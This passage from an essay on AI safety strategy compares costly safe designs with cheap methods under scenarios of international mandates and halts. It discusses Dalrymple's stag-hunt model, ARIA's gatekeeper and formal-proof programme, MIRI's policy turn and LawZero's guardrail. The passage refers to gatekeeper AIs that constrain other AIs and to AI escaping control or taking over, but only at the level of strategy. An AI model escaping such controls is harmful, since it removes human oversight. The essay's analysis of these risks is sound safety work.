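However, a modest saving may achieve nothing. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on how safety costs change as AI improves, argues that they will typically rise to a peak and then fall. It also treats safety as a matter of degree, so any given level of spending leaves a certain amount of risk at each level of capability. Suppose developers will spend at most 30% of their budgets on safety, and keeping the risk below 1% takes 10% of the budget now, 50% at the peak and 20% afterwards. Research that lowers the peak to 35% still leaves them short at the most dangerous time, and they need a further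 cut of five percentage points. A team that delivers that last cut seems to have done everything, although it could not have succeeded without the earlier work.

### Research that makes agreement more likely

So far, the probabilities of the four situations have been fixed. But states may be more willing to agree on a safer design if researchers have shown that it works, which would give the research a value that the first table leaves out. Dalrymple's plan for ARIA includes a game-theoretic model of this.

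Two players each choose between mainstream AI and a safe path. On the safe path they use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, for *T* years, and earn a fraction *a* of what unrestricted AI would have earned them. After that, the world is well enough defended for them to use AI freely. The model discounts future income by 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate when Dalrymple wrote. The value of the safe path, as a share of the value of unrestricted AI that works, is then

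*α* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − 1.0533⁻ᵀ)

Dalrymple thought people saw the safe path as taking 30 years and earning 3%, which makes *α* about 23%. He hoped a successful programme would persuade them that the path would take 13 years and earn 6%, raising *α* to about 54%.

The difference matters because, in the model, mainstream AI has an even chance of ending in an accident that leaves everyone with nothing. A player that races while the other is careful nearly always wins, and so can expect about 50%. At 23%, both players would rather race. At 54%, a player that expects the other to be careful does better by being careful too, but one that expects the other to race will still race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt their partners. Good research would give states a reason to keep an agreement once they trusted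 each other, but it would not create that trust.

Nearly all the improvement comes from finishing sooner. If the safe path took 13 years but still earned only 3%, *α* would be about 52%. Doubling the income adds less than two percentage points. On this model, a researcher should try to shorten the period of restraint before making the restricted systems more profitable.

The result depends heavily on how impatient the players are. Investors may discount the future at 5.33%, but at 1% the 30-year path would be worth about 75%, and states would have had a reason to cooperate before anyone did the research. The model also assumes that the loser on the safe path gets at least 99% as much as the winner. A government that expects its rival to use those years to gain a military advantage would reject that assumption, and a better technical design would not change its mind.

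### Planning for the situation where the work matters

A researcher working on a costly design has good reason to plan for a mandate, even an unlikely one, because in the example the design does most of its good under a mandate. The researcher might keep training records in a form that foreign inspectors could check, even though this slows the work and no customer would pay for it.

*Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a 2022 reply to a very pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky, recommends a general version of this. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A player who is far behind should identify those cards and play as if one of them will come, because playing safely only delays the loss. According to the essay, a plan to prevent an AI catastrophe will probably need several things to go right, but it can be reasonable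 to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. For someone working on a costly design, coordination is one of those other things.

The low probability of a mandate can be ignored when deciding how to build the costly design, since it is the same for every version, but not when deciding whether to build it. If states do impose a mandate, the costly design in the example is worth 0.18 and the cheap method 0.04. Someone who considers only that situation will conclude that the costly design is four and a half times as good, although the two are about equal over all four situations.

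The mistake gets worse with each further assumption. A researcher might assume there will be a mandate because the design is pointless without one, then assume inspectors can detect agents because the mandate is pointless if they can't, and then assume the training method works on large models. If the chances are 12%, 50% and 20%, the researcher is planning for a scenario with a 1.2% chance of happening. A commenter on the essay recalls Yudkowsky saying that people can make this kind of assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea.

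Other commenters objected that a card player can list every out, but nobody can do that for AI. A researcher who sees a mandate as the only hope may dismiss a promising low-cost method, or oppose a halt that would have worked. One commenter doubted that the advice would work for a hundred people without shared leadership, because they would pick different outs and get in each other's way. The essay's answer is that people without a real out should look for one rather than settle for whatever comes closest, which is sensible but very different from telling them to plan for a particular out.

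*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans that still work when some of their conditions fail. If a plan needs three independent conditions and each has a 30% chance of holding, it succeeds less than 3% of the time. If any one is enough, it succeeds about 66% of the time. A funder can get some of this breadth by supporting a cheap method, a costly design and work on verification, while each team specialises in one. The conditions are not really independent, though. A world with too little political will for a mandate probably has too little for a halt, so backing both gives less protection than it would if the conditions were independent.

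Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good someone could do in it. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought argues that the good done by preventing a takeover depends partly on how well the future would otherwise go, and not only on the higher risk and smaller number of people working on it that are often given as reasons to plan for the earliest scenario. It estimates that the future would be worth 30 to 50% more if automation came in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because there would be less danger of a few people seizing power. At the upper estimate, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 one.

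The same adjustment could be made for coordination, since a future that states reach through a shared mandate may be better than one a single company reaches by outpacing everyone else. If futures with a mandate were worth 40% more than the others, the costly design's total in the first table would rise to about 0.044 and the cheap method's to 0.039.

But Forethought also points out that when society has more time to respond to a risk, other people are more likely to deal with it, which leaves less for any one person to do. States that had agreed to require non-agentic systems would probably spend billions on building them. Ten researchers who start today would then matter mainly for results that more money could not produce quickly, such as those from experiments that have to be run one after another.

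The best choice also depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought thinks that researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the shorter timelines, where skilled people will be scarcer than money. It thinks funders have more leverage in the 2035 scenario, because they will have time to spend well. A costly design that needs many years of work therefore suits funders better. A researcher who expects automation by 2027 has little reason to begin one, unless a halt will provide the time to finish it.

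### What funders and research groups have chosen

ARIA has moved away from a plan that depended on coordination. Its programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that models the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that second AI within agreed limits. The programme's leaders hoped to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers, which would have amounted to a design mandate.

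In November 2025, the agency dropped its search for a machine learning team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. The value of a dedicated team also seemed "much lower" than at the start, because he now expected many of the capabilities it would have developed to arrive soon anyway. Those capabilities were still as useful to the programme, but paying a team to develop them would add less.

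The political forecast had also changed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. If the chance of a mandate-only future in the first table fell from 12% to 6%, and the chance of no coordination rose by the same amount, the costly design's total would drop to 0.025 while the cheap method's would stay at 0.037. ARIA's response was broadly consistent with those figures. It moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools that help AI agents write software with mathematical proofs of correctness, and chose cybersecurity as the first use.

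One possible product is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. A water company can install one without a treaty and whether or not other companies do. The firewall protects against attackers whether or not they use AI, but it would do much less than a gatekeeper to prevent the most capable AI from escaping human control.

ARIA is still pursuing some of what a mandate would require. Ammann also wants proofs that a regulator can check without trusting the company that produced them or learning its secrets, which an inspector enforcing a mandate would need. Cheaper proofs could also reduce the safety cost of guaranteed safe AI later, so the new programme may help a costly design more than its present aims suggest.

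MIRI chose differently, saying in its 2024 strategy update that it expected policy and communications to be a higher priority than research from then on. This makes sense for a group that thinks *r* is close to zero for any design in the time available. If a halt would cut the risk by 40 points, a campaign that raised the chance of a halt from 8% to 9% would lower the overall risk by 0.4 points, more than five times as much as the ten researchers on the costly design in the earlier example. Someone who expected a halt to collapse within a few years would put its benefit much lower.

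The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, yet it was among LawZero's first donors, alongside Skype's founding engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Supporting both is reasonable if halts are temporary, since a safer design would be needed when the prohibition ended. It is harder to justify for someone who thinks a halt would last and would be as easy to agree on as a mandate, because the costly design does worst under those two conditions.

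LawZero's work could be useful in more than one situation. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio said he had founded it to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, and donations let it work on a system that companies might not buy. But the guardrail it is developing first could be useful without any coordination. When the Gates Foundation gave it a grant in August 2025, LawZero (2025) said Scientist AI would help with scientific research and drug discovery as well as new guardrails. A donor could support that work without taking a view on whether states will ever sign a treaty.

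Bengio does not think a technical solution will be enough. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he said that people could misuse even a safe method for political reasons, and that LawZero's board would help decide whom to work with and how to share the results. He had found that many leaders of AI companies share his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good.

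Government support could make a mandate more likely. Canada signed a letter of intent in early 2026 to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*. Months later, Canada and Germany announced their larger commitment. A government that has paid for a safer design has a reason to argue for it in negotiations. But neither country is home to the leading AI companies, so they would have to persuade the United States and China.

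The guardrail and the full design use the same predictor, so work on one should help the other up to a point. But LawZero still has to decide whether its best people should make the guardrail fast enough to check millions of actions a day or build the full system that states would need if they ever decided to require one.
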